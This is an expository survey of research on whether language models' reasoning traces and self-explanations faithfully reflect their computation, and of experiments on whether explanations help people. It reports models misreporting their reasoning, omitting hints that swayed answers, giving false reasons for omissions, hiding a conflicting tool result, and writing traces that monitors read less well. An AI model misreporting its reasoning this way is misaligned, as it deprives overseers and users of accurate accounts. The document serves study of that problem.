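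## Tests of models' own accounts of how they reached an answer

Researchers need a model's activations to draw an attribution graph or train a sparse autoencoder, but most users have only the text the model writes. That text may include a reasoning trace before the answer, or a reply to a question such as "How did you get that?" Both read like a person's account of their own thinking, but a model can learn to write convincing accounts without learning to describe its own computation.

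### Why a trace is part of the computation

Suppose a bank gives a language model the two records from the loan example, and the model writes, "The applicant declares no default. The bureau lists one. The records disagree, so a clerk should check the file." Each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so the first two sentences are part of the input when the model produces "disagree". Those sentences are real intermediate states, and changing one can change everything the model writes after it.

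In a narrow sense the text is a complete state, because the prompt, the trace so far and the parameters are enough to calculate the probabilities of the next token. But that calculation passes through many layers of activations, and the trace contains none of them. A fact in the prompt can also influence any later token directly, through attention. For example, an applicant's birthplace given in the prompt might make "disagree" slightly more probable whenever the bureau's entry is ambiguous, even though every sentence in the trace looks like a sensible step.

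A model can perform only a limited number of sequential steps in each pass through its layers, so it has to store some results of a long calculation as tokens. A reader commenting on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a summary of a 2025 study of omissions in reasoning traces, concluded that a model can use an obvious hint within a single pass but would probably have to write out a long chain of inferences.

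### Planting a hint

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues added biasing material to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their written reasoning never mentioned it.

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied this design to reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint and looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer. The trace mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. On harder questions, the rates were 44% lower for Claude and 32% lower for R1. When the hint was information from unauthorised access, Anthropic reports rates of 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that omitted the hint were longer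 on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong option. In 10,276 runs, the model switched to that option. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these runs. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted it poorly.

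Young scored the same traces with a second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| Hint planted in the question | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
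| The question's metadata contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap is large for the professor hint because a keyword search counts any mention, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A trace can mention the professor and then present the answer as the result of an independent argument. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young argues that a single faithfulness rate is therefore not an objective property of a model. DeepSeek-R1's rate, for example, was 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Chen and colleagues'. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and updates to the model may all have contributed to the difference. Even at the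 higher rate, about a quarter of the traces did not acknowledge a hint that had changed the answer.

Users who see only the final answer learn even less. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though an answer may also omit the hint because it is a short summary.

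### Whether an omission makes a trace unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that these tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A transformer does many things in parallel, so any account in sentences must omit most of them. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they had more compute for generating text.

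A trace can be accurate but incomplete. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that traces that omit a hint are often not purely rationalisations written after the fact. On this view, the written steps help the model reach its answer even when the hint biases them towards it, and mentioning the hint may not help with that.

This supports treating the trace as a record of some steps, but not as an explanation of the answer. In these experiments, only the hint differs between the two versions of the question, so the hint is what changed the answer. Similarly, if an applicant's birthplace had swayed a bank's decision, an accurate list of the other considerations would be of little use to the applicant.

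A hint's influence can also be present before the model writes anything. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to predict whether a model would use a hint. They report that probes applied before the first token of the trace did as well as a language model that read the whole trace, and that probes applied after the trace did better.

### Cutting and altering the trace

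A different kind of test checks whether the answer depends on the model's written reasoning by changing that reasoning. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short, adding mistakes to it and paraphrasing it. The effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning traces after each sentence and made it answer immediately. Let p_i be the model's confidence in its preferred answer after sentence i. The "commitment boundary" is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence, p_i − p_(i−1). If a trace has four sentences and the confidence after each is 0.10, 0.15, 0.90 and 0.92, the boundary is the third sentence.

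The tests covered three models on mathematics, logic and science, and included only traces that had substantially raised the model's confidence in its answer. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. This model reached the boundary after 43–68% of the trace, depending on the task, whereas gemma-4-26B-A4B-it often reached it after 13–23%. Sentences after the boundary often expressed doubt or rechecked the answer, but the answer stayed the same.

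Scalena and colleagues then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for competition mathematics. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when the alterations came after it. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%. The comparison is somewhat biased towards their conclusion, because the model could still read the intact first part of the trace when the alterations came later.

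The model does use the later sentences, since altering half the numbers in them still changed the answer in 28% of runs. The description of these sentences as "epiphenomenal", meaning that they have little or no effect on the answer, is therefore too strong. A check that finds no mistake also leaves the answer unchanged, even if it would have caught a mistake if there had been one.

An answer can also depend on a trace without depending on the reasoning in it. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) replaced the correct answer in the traces of four Qwen3 models with the title of an irrelevant paragraph. The models still had all the evidence, but 40% to 58% of their correct answers became wrong. In 28% to 39% of cases, the model gave the inserted title as its answer. Deleting steps made only 5% to 11% of answers wrong, which suggests that the models often copied the trace's conclusion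 instead of working through its steps again.

Cutting a trace also removes information, so a changed answer does not prove that the missing sentences were steps in an argument. *CRoS* (2026) shows that rewarding models for answers that changed after a cut led them to write shorter, less informative traces, which often failed to derive the answer. Rewarding models for sensitivity to inserted mistakes led them to explore and correct themselves less.

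### Inserting a reason and asking about it

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, that almost always included Einstein. They then began the reasoning trace with a reason to leave him out. In one version the reason was hatred of humans, and in a milder version it was that propagandists had misused his name. Afterwards they asked the models why Einstein was missing.

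| Model | Hostile reason: item still listed | Hostile reason: influence disclosed | Mild reason: item still listed | Mild reason: influence disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 5.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 1.0% | 13.9% | 14.2% |

The inserted text clearly affected the lists, but the models usually explained the omission differently, for example by saying they wanted to cover a variety of fields. The disclosure rates for DeepSeek-R1 are somewhat too low because Hao and colleagues asked the question after every run, including those in which the item was still on the list and there was no omission to explain. If none of the replies from those runs counted as disclosure, counting only real omissions raises R1's rate for the mild reason from 35% to about 63%. The rate for the hostile reason rises only to about 7%,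 so the main finding stands.

### Traces from current commercial models

Outsiders cannot run most of these tests on the leading commercial models because the developers do not publish the full traces or let users edit them. The main evidence about these models therefore comes from the developers' own reports.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, describes three kinds of test that OpenAI uses on its models. In each, a second model, the monitor, reads the trace. Depending on the test, it has to determine whether a planted change influenced the answer, which steps the model took, or whether the output has a certain property, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The monitor's score is the share of positive cases it catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that always answers "yes" scores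 0.

By this measure, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's traces are less informative than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra writes shorter traces, and more of them are empty or nearly so. Most of the difference disappears in longer traces, but not in a test that adds a patient's opinion to a health question. In that test, the opinion shifts Astra's answers, but the trace gives a rationale that looks independent of the opinion. Astra cites the opinion in its final answers more often than Sol does. Readers may therefore learn something from the answer that they would not learn from the trace, which is the reverse of what Young found.

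Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 does not always write down its reasoning about how it will be graded, and that the model's reasoning text is somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

### Comparing a self-report with the internal steps

Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku used attribution graphs to trace how the model added 36 and 59. The model used two parallel paths, one to estimate the size of the sum and the other to work out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method also gives 95, so nobody could discover the mismatch from the text alone. The mismatch probably arose because the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to learn the calculation itself in some other way.

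Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for an arithmetic problem. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, so a reader would assume that the number came from the tool. An attribution graph showed that the model had computed an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, and that this outweighed the tool's result. The model may have left out the conflict partly because the system prompt described the tool's outputs as hidden from the user, but the prompt also included an instruction to report results accurately.

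### Translating internal states into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first suspected this explanation of the tool case because of a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, takes an activation vector h from one layer and writes a short description z. The other, the reconstructor, reads only z and produces a vector ĥ. Training adjusts both to make ĥ as close to h as possible.

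The score is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where E is the average over many activations and h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing h̄, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. Nothing in the score requires readable text, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the text leading up to each activation, and then penalised the verbalizer for drifting away from that style.

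The NLA's descriptions helped researchers investigate why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. They suggested that the model was treating the users as native Russian speakers, which led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. But the descriptions also contain many false details about the text the model was reading, and the rate of these errors stayed roughly flat during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend looking for recurring themes and testing them by other methods.

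### Identifying a state without explaining it

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows only that a description picks out the right activation, not that it is right about what the activation does. In their example, a description contains a list of words that activate a state, such as "sorry", and an interpretation of the state as a decision to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may be able to recover the activation from the words alone, so the interpretation could be false without lowering the score.

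Suppose a verbalizer for the loan network describes the hidden state (1, 0) as "the applicant is hiding something", and uses this phrase for no other state. The reconstructor can learn to return (1, 0) from this phrase every time, although the phrase is false whenever the bureau has made a mistake. The phrase "exactly one record shows a default" is true and gets the same score. Neither phrase explains how the network turns (1, 0) into a flag.

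*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that verbalizers and reconstructors trained together consistently developed private codes, in which the reconstruction relied on false wording. These were artificial tests where the researchers knew the truth about every state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in the Claude NLAs, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the scores only slightly. That result makes a code based on exact wording unlikely, but it doesn't rule out one based on the meaning of false statements, which paraphrasing and translation preserve.

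Šekrst and Geld propose that an independent check must be able to refute an explanation, and that it must be a check the verbalizer's training could never have adapted to. They cite the randomisation checks on heatmaps as a precedent. For an NLA, a tester would predict what the model will do when the state is changed, and then change it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already run a few such checks. In one, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description indicated a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the new line ended in a word such as "mouse" or "house". Šekrst and Geld accept that this connects the state to the output, but point out that the evidence came from the model's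 behaviour, not from the reconstruction score.

Their condition is hardest to meet for the behaviour that natural language autoencoders are supposed to detect. If a description says that a model believes it is being tested, researchers can make the prompt more realistic and check whether such descriptions become rarer, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did. Šekrst and Geld reply that the descriptions would also become rarer if the state merely tracked how artificial the prompt looked. Outside checks are easier when the fact is on record. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays by writers whose native languages are known, but success on this test would confirm only what a state contains.

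A single state may not preserve information about how it was produced. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, built activations by arithmetic on analogies, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The natural language autoencoder usually named the result but rarely the subtracted word. To follow a process, researchers need several states and the connections between them. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, move toward this by tracking how concepts pass from layer to layer as a model writes each token, and use the pattern to detect unfaithful reasoning traces.

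### Whether models have privileged access to their own states

A model has privileged access if it can report facts about its own states that an outsider could not infer from the same text. Barez and colleagues list privileged access among the core hypotheses of research on network internals. The best evidence for it comes from experiments in which researchers add a vector for a concept to a model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite work by Lindsey showing that models can sometimes name the concept. The concept appears nowhere in the text, so a correct report has to draw on the altered activations.

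Naming what a state contains is easier than explaining what it did. Šekrst and Geld compare this with research on people. In a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, then the researchers secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants did not notice and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The researchers knew the reasons were wrong only because they had a separate record of the choice.

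Similar experiments with models edit a reasoning trace and test whether the model notices. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) covers reasoning models publicly available in May 2026. Its conclusions would need revision if newer models detected changes much more accurately, or were especially good at detecting changes to their own traces.

### What a supervisor can learn from text alone

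Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, ask whether a supervisor who sees only text can tell knowledge from invention. One of their examples is a question about what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded. An honest model should answer if the study exists and decline if it does not. But a model whose replies depend only on the question must behave the same way in both cases. To be honest with a probability of at least 1 − ε in each case, it would have to answer with at least that probability and also decline with at least that probability. This is impossible when ε is below 0.5, because the two probabilities would add up to more than 1.

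The proof is valid, but it treats the model as fixed. If the study existed, the training data might mention it, and training would then produce a different model. The second theorem is more relevant to supervision. If the supervisor doesn't have the resources to check a plausible invented answer, that answer looks the same as a true one and gets the same reward, so training on that reward cannot teach the model to tell them apart.

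Mason and Anand also asked models from four families how confident they were. In random pairs of one correct and one invented answer, the correct answer had the higher stated confidence only 28% to 36% of the time. These self-reports were misleading, but they still carried some information. A supervisor who treated higher confidence as a warning would identify the invented answer 64% to 72% of the time. A measure of how widely the model spread its probabilities over possible next tokens did slightly better, at 75.7%. Stated confidence is also easier to distort than these probabilities, because developers can train a model to express confidence differently.

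### Which transitions a trace can reveal

A trace can show transitions in which the model writes down a result and later uses it. These transitions are most likely in calculations too long for one pass, and anyone who can edit the trace can test for them. In the bank's case, an examiner could change "The bureau lists one" to "The bureau lists none" and let the model continue. If the flag disappears, the model was using that sentence.

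The trace cannot show the transitions inside a forward pass, including those that produced the trace's own sentences. It may also fail to show that something in the prompt influenced the answer directly, or that the answer was fixed before the model began to write. For example, an applicant's birthplace could affect the decision without changing the trace. Varying the birthplace in the prompt could reveal the influence, but the examiner would need the model's activations to find out how it worked.

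## Experiments with people: what explanations let them understand

An examiner who has a model's reasoning trace, or even its activations, still has to understand them. Since about 2018, researchers have run controlled experiments in which people study explanations of a model and then answer questions about it. The earlier experiments mostly tested heatmaps, surrogate models and simple formulas. Several from 2025 and 2026 tested explanations written by language models.

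### Ways to test understanding

In a forward simulation test, a person studies some of a model's inputs and outputs and then predicts its output on new inputs. In a counterfactual simulation test, the person sees one input with its output and predicts what the model would do if the input were different. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a language model that answers "yes" when asked whether dolphins swim, and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would expect the model to answer "yes" for starfish too. If the model answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

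The loan network, which flags files whose two records disagree, shows what each kind of test can establish.

| Test | Question to a clerk | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Will the network flag this new file? | The clerk knows how outputs depend on inputs |
| Counterfactual simulation | It flagged a file with one default. Would it flag the same file with two? | The clerk knows what a particular change would do |
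| Stating the rule | What does the network look for? | The clerk can put the rule into words |
| Finding a planted error | Should the network have flagged this file? | The clerk knows what the right output is, and perhaps why the network got it wrong |
| Self-rating | How well do you understand the network, from 1 to 7? | The clerk feels confident |

The self-rating is the only one of these measures that captures confidence alone. The simulation tests come closest to testing the abilities that Hills requires for understanding why, because they use cases that nobody has explained. But a clerk could pass them by memorising the outputs for all four files. *ALMANACS* (2023), a set of tests for explanations of language models, therefore uses questions that differ systematically from the ones the predictor has studied.

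Even perfect predictions would not show that the clerk knew the steps, because the alternative loan network gives the same outputs. Asking what happens when part of the network breaks would test knowledge of the steps, but none of the main experiments included such a question. Most of their results therefore concern what people know about a model's behaviour, which is only part of knowing how its outputs arise.

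A prediction test can also be too easy because some explanations give away the output, or because a person who knows the right answer can often guess what an accurate model will predict. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided the first problem by testing people on examples other than the explained ones, or on altered versions of the explained ones. They avoided the second by choosing test examples so that the model was wrong on half of them.

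### Tasks on which explanations helped

People predict a model's output well when they can see a short formula for it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people on an online platform for paid tasks. Participants saw descriptions of New York apartments and a model's estimates of their prices. The model used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and only some participants saw its formula. Everyone saw the same apartments and estimates, except for one apartment on which the two models disagreed.

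In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, those who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's estimates best. The published test statistic corresponds to an advantage of about 0.9 standard deviations over the other groups that had a model. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave similar results. These results are the best evidence that an explanation can convey a process, since the formula contains every step the model takes. They come from a model with two inputs, a few multiplications and a sum.

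Hase and Bansal tested methods for explaining neural networks on 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The students predicted the networks' outputs before and after seeing the explanations. With LIME, which fits a simple formula near one input, their accuracy on the income task rose by 11 percentage points from about 71%. With a network built to compare each input with stored examples, their accuracy on altered inputs rose by 9.5 points from about 63%.

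None of the other methods had a clear effect, including one that combined several explanations. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, grouping the same responses in two ways, and on average one in 20 would pass the usual significance test by chance even if the explanations had no effect. The estimates are also imprecise. The improvement with LIME could plausibly be from 2 to 20 points.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger test of heatmaps, with 1,150 paid online participants. Each person studied 15 images in three sessions. After each session, they predicted the model's answer for seven new images without seeing heatmaps.

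| Task | Accuracy after studying images alone | Accuracy with the best heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf or husky, where the model relied on the background | 62.9% | 84.1% (GradCAM) |
| Leaves from two plant families | 78.6% | 86.3% (SmoothGrad) |
| Kit fox or red fox, where the model was often wrong | 58.8% | 62.6%, not a reliable gain |

The figures are from the final session. The first task resembles the case of the classifier that LIME showed was relying on snow. Anyone can recognise snow once a heatmap marks it, so the explanation gave people a rule they could apply to the next picture. The gain on leaves is smaller but perhaps more impressive, because the participants were not botanists and leaf shape does not distinguish the two families. For these two tasks, Colin and colleagues give good evidence that heatmaps taught people something about how a model would behave.

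### When the explanation omits the deciding fact

For the foxes, however, a heatmap might show that the model looked at the ears, but not whether it was looking for pointed ears or broad ones. Colin and colleagues describe this as knowing "where" to look without knowing "what" to look for. Across their three tasks, heatmaps helped less when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike, but three tasks are too few to establish a general rule.

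One of the film reviews that Hase and Bansal used shows the same kind of gap. The network classified the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. When "bittersweet" was changed to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid", the network classified it as negative. LIME had given tiny weights to all the words it listed, including the three that changed, so a careful reader would have expected the classification to stay the same. Another method, Anchor, gave only the rule that the network would probably classify a review as positive if it contained "bittersweet", which gives no prediction for a review without that word. After seeing explanations, people got only seven of 13 predictions right.

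In these cases, a reader who relied on LIME's weights would have been more likely to get the answer wrong, so trying harder would not have helped.

### When people do not use what is there

Researchers can tell a poor explanation from a good one that people fail to use only if they know exactly what the right explanation is. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore invented both the data and the "AI" in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. Their 200 participants saw wiggly curves, each with an added peak (class A) or valley (class B) that looked much like the random wiggles around it. A heatmap marked the part of the curve that determined the class. After 20 examples with feedback, participants had to classify another 20 curves as the AI would.

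For some groups, the researchers shifted the heatmap so that part of it marked an irrelevant stretch of the curve.

| Share of the marked area that was relevant | Participants | Average accuracy (guessing gives 50%) | Participants who named the real rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Poor explanations did harm, since nobody in the bottom two groups scored above 75%. The top group saw everything they needed on the screen, with a heatmap for the place and a curve for the shape. Even so, only some of them scored very well, while others scored close to chance, and Baer and colleagues could not say why. Only about a quarter of the group could name the rule. Some participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern, so a good score on a prediction test does not guarantee that a person can explain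 the model.

These results also help to interpret a surprising finding by Colin and colleagues, that a heatmap's faithfulness score did not predict how much it helped people. The heatmaps they compared came from different methods and also differed in appearance and complexity. Baer and colleagues changed only the position of the marked area, and found that correctness mattered, at least when it fell from 100% to 70%. It is still unclear whether a fall to 85% matters.

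In the apartment experiments, seeing the process made people worse at spotting a mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its estimate for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. Participants who could see the formula, and so the cause of the error, stayed closer to the model's estimate than those who could not, by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who had no model estimated the price better than people who saw the model's estimate.

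This is a case of overreliance, which means following a system when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the odd layout. In their fourth experiment, they showed some participants a note that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected the error better in the third experiment, where everyone estimated the prices before seeing the model. The eight-feature formula seems to have overwhelmed people most. Those who saw it predicted the model's prices less accurately than people who saw no formula, although it described the model's steps completely and correctly.

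Distraction explains the overreliance better than the alternative, that the formula made people trust the model more. In the first experiment, people who saw the short formula were slightly more confident in the model than those who saw eight features and no formula, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. That difference did not recur reliably in the second experiment, but the overreliance did.

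Professional training does not always prevent such problems. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 to learn how they used two common tools for finding problems in models. One tool calculated SHAP values, and the other fitted models that add up a separate curve for each feature. According to Jude's (2020) summary of the study, the data scientists tended to trust the tools too much.

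### The illusion of explanatory depth

Most people would say they know how a refrigerator works, but would struggle to explain it step by step. Waytz (2017) uses this example to introduce the illusion of explanatory depth, which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named in 2002. In their experiments, people rated their understanding of everyday devices, wrote detailed explanations of how the devices worked, and then rated their understanding again. The second ratings were lower because trying to explain the devices had revealed gaps that people had not noticed. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) described lay explanations as remarkably coarse and often inconsistent, but suggested that scientists may not be so different.

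In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues tested whether people without technical training overestimate how well they understand an AI system. The system predicted whether borrowers would default and explained its predictions one at a time, so users had to work out its general behavior themselves. Users rated their own understanding lower after taking a test on the system, which suggests that the explanations of single predictions had made them overconfident.

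A fall in self-ratings is an imprecise measure of what a person has misunderstood. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also lowers people's ratings of their own understanding. Some of the fall may therefore come from a general loss of confidence after any hard question. Comparing ratings with test scores gives better evidence.

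Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested explanations on 189 people who had to choose the best age to start claiming a US state pension. A third practised with useful explanations, such as that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. Another third got empty ones, such as that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The rest got none.

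On the test, participants' average error was 2.5 years with useful explanations, 3.1 with empty ones and 2.9 with none. The advantage of useful explanations over none was not quite statistically significant for error, but it was for the bonus participants earned for accuracy. Participants were equally satisfied with the program, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, whether its explanations were useful or empty.

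Other ratings were more informative, since people who did better on the test also tended to say that the practice had prepared them well and that the explanations had helped. But these ratings were more closely related to people's scores than to which explanations they had received. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people's ratings of explanations predicted whether they would answer correctly. In the experiment with curves, ratings were related to accuracy only among people whose heatmaps were fully correct, so people with misleading heatmaps, who most needed to know that they had not understood, could not tell.

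These experiments show that a person can be satisfied with an explanation without having learned anything. That satisfaction could lead people to stop asking questions too soon, but the experiments don't prove that it does, because participants had no way to ask any.

### Explanations written by language models

An explanation in ordinary sentences avoids some of a heatmap's difficulties because it can state the criterion directly. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4 would answer altered versions of yes-or-no questions. The volunteers first saw only GPT-4's answer to the original question, then its explanation as well. With the explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

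Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations help people understand the model, but the evidence that they helped the people in this study is weak. The gain of two percentage points is about 14 more correct answers out of 700. The explanations also always came in the second phase, so practice or a second look could account for some of the gain. The volunteers' confidence rose much more than their accuracy did.

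The volunteers' notes show when an explanation was useful. One volunteer read in an explanation that free school lunches go to eligible students, and used this criterion to answer a question about whether students are guaranteed lunch. Another explanation depended on "all conditions" being met, but the new question changed a condition it had not covered, so the volunteer was unsure. A third explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A volunteer took this as a sign that the model would call police work dangerous, although the comparison did not settle what the model would answer. It was persuasive enough to distract the volunteer from a simpler guess that might have been right.

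Hong and Roth also had language models take the test in place of people. Explanations raised a weaker model's score by about 30 points and a stronger model's by about 15. A model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. Researchers who substitute models for human participants could therefore greatly overestimate how much an explanation helps people.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) used only models as predictors and covered more recent systems. Explanations from two Qwen3-series models of very different sizes did not help any of five predictors. When the researchers trained the models to explain themselves better, the new explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. If people respond the same way, detailed but false explanations may harm the predictions of better-informed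 readers most, though nobody has tested this on people.

A language model can also explain another method's output, such as a chart of feature scores. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated their understanding of such charts higher when a model had written an explanation, and they trusted the charts more. Empty explanations can also get high ratings of this kind. The study did not test what people could predict, so it shows that model-written explanations reassure people, but not whether people learn anything from them.

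### Whether explanations improve decisions

Many recent experiments measure whether people make better decisions when an AI system's advice comes with an explanation, which is a more practical outcome than understanding. Haag (2026) combined the results of 33 such studies in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. Advice with an explanation improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, but by only 0.09 compared with the same kind of advice alone, so most of the improvement came from the advice. If people's accuracy had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the explanation would add less than one point.

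The gain was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias. In those with a low risk it was 0.05, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The type of explanation made no clear difference. Haag excluded studies in which people had to predict the model's output, so these figures neither confirm nor contradict the results on simulatability. A person can make good decisions by following accurate advice without understanding it, and someone who understands a model perfectly may have little to add to its advice.

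Experts may not benefit more from explanations than lay people do. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed 16 experimental conditions with explanations, covering 1,423 people. Expert dermatologists did no better with explanations than with the AI's advice alone. A procedure that combined independent judgements from people and the AI raised their accuracy by three percentage points, and it beat advice with explanations in 11 of the 16 conditions.

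Explanations do help on some tasks, though averages across tasks can hide this. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments and found that all three kinds of explanation it examined reliably improved people's ability to detect deceptive text, but did little for people judging whether a text was positive or negative. Most readers can already tell whether a review is favourable, but few know which words give away a fake, so they had more to learn from explanations when detecting deception. This difference supports the study's recommendation to find out what people get wrong without an explanation before designing one.

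More persuasive wording does not seem to help. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasive a language model's explanations were. When people saw only the AI's prediction, 24 of 80 were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with persuasive ones. This comparison was exploratory and the groups were small, but the result is consistent with persuasive text making people less willing to overrule the AI's mistakes.

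The studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly support the earlier findings. Explanations still raise people's confidence more reliably than their test scores, and they help most when they give people a criterion they lacked and can apply to the next case.

### Paid participants and real applicants

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who had no stake in the decisions being explained. Colin and colleagues paid participants $1.40 for five to eight minutes, and Baer and colleagues paid £3 for about 12 minutes. An applicant who has been refused a mortgage may spend days on the refusal letter, show it to a friend or hire a lawyer. The near-chance scores in the curve experiment might partly reflect a lack of effort, so real applicants might do better, but they might also do worse if they are upset, short of time or unfamiliar with the language of credit.

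The samples also leave people out. Baer and colleagues recruited only people with a university degree and a good record on the platform, and excluded anyone who twice failed a comprehension check. This is sensible for measuring the effect of a heatmap, but a bank's letters also go to applicants who would have been excluded.

The tasks also differ from an applicant's situation. Participants usually saw 15 or more examples and could look for a pattern, whereas most applicants see only the decision about them. Participants had no stake in whether the model was fair. The researchers had no reason to hide anything from them, but a lender may choose the explanation least likely to prompt a complaint. Most tests had two possible answers and allowed no follow-up questions, so they provide little evidence about what people learn by questioning a chatbot for half an hour.

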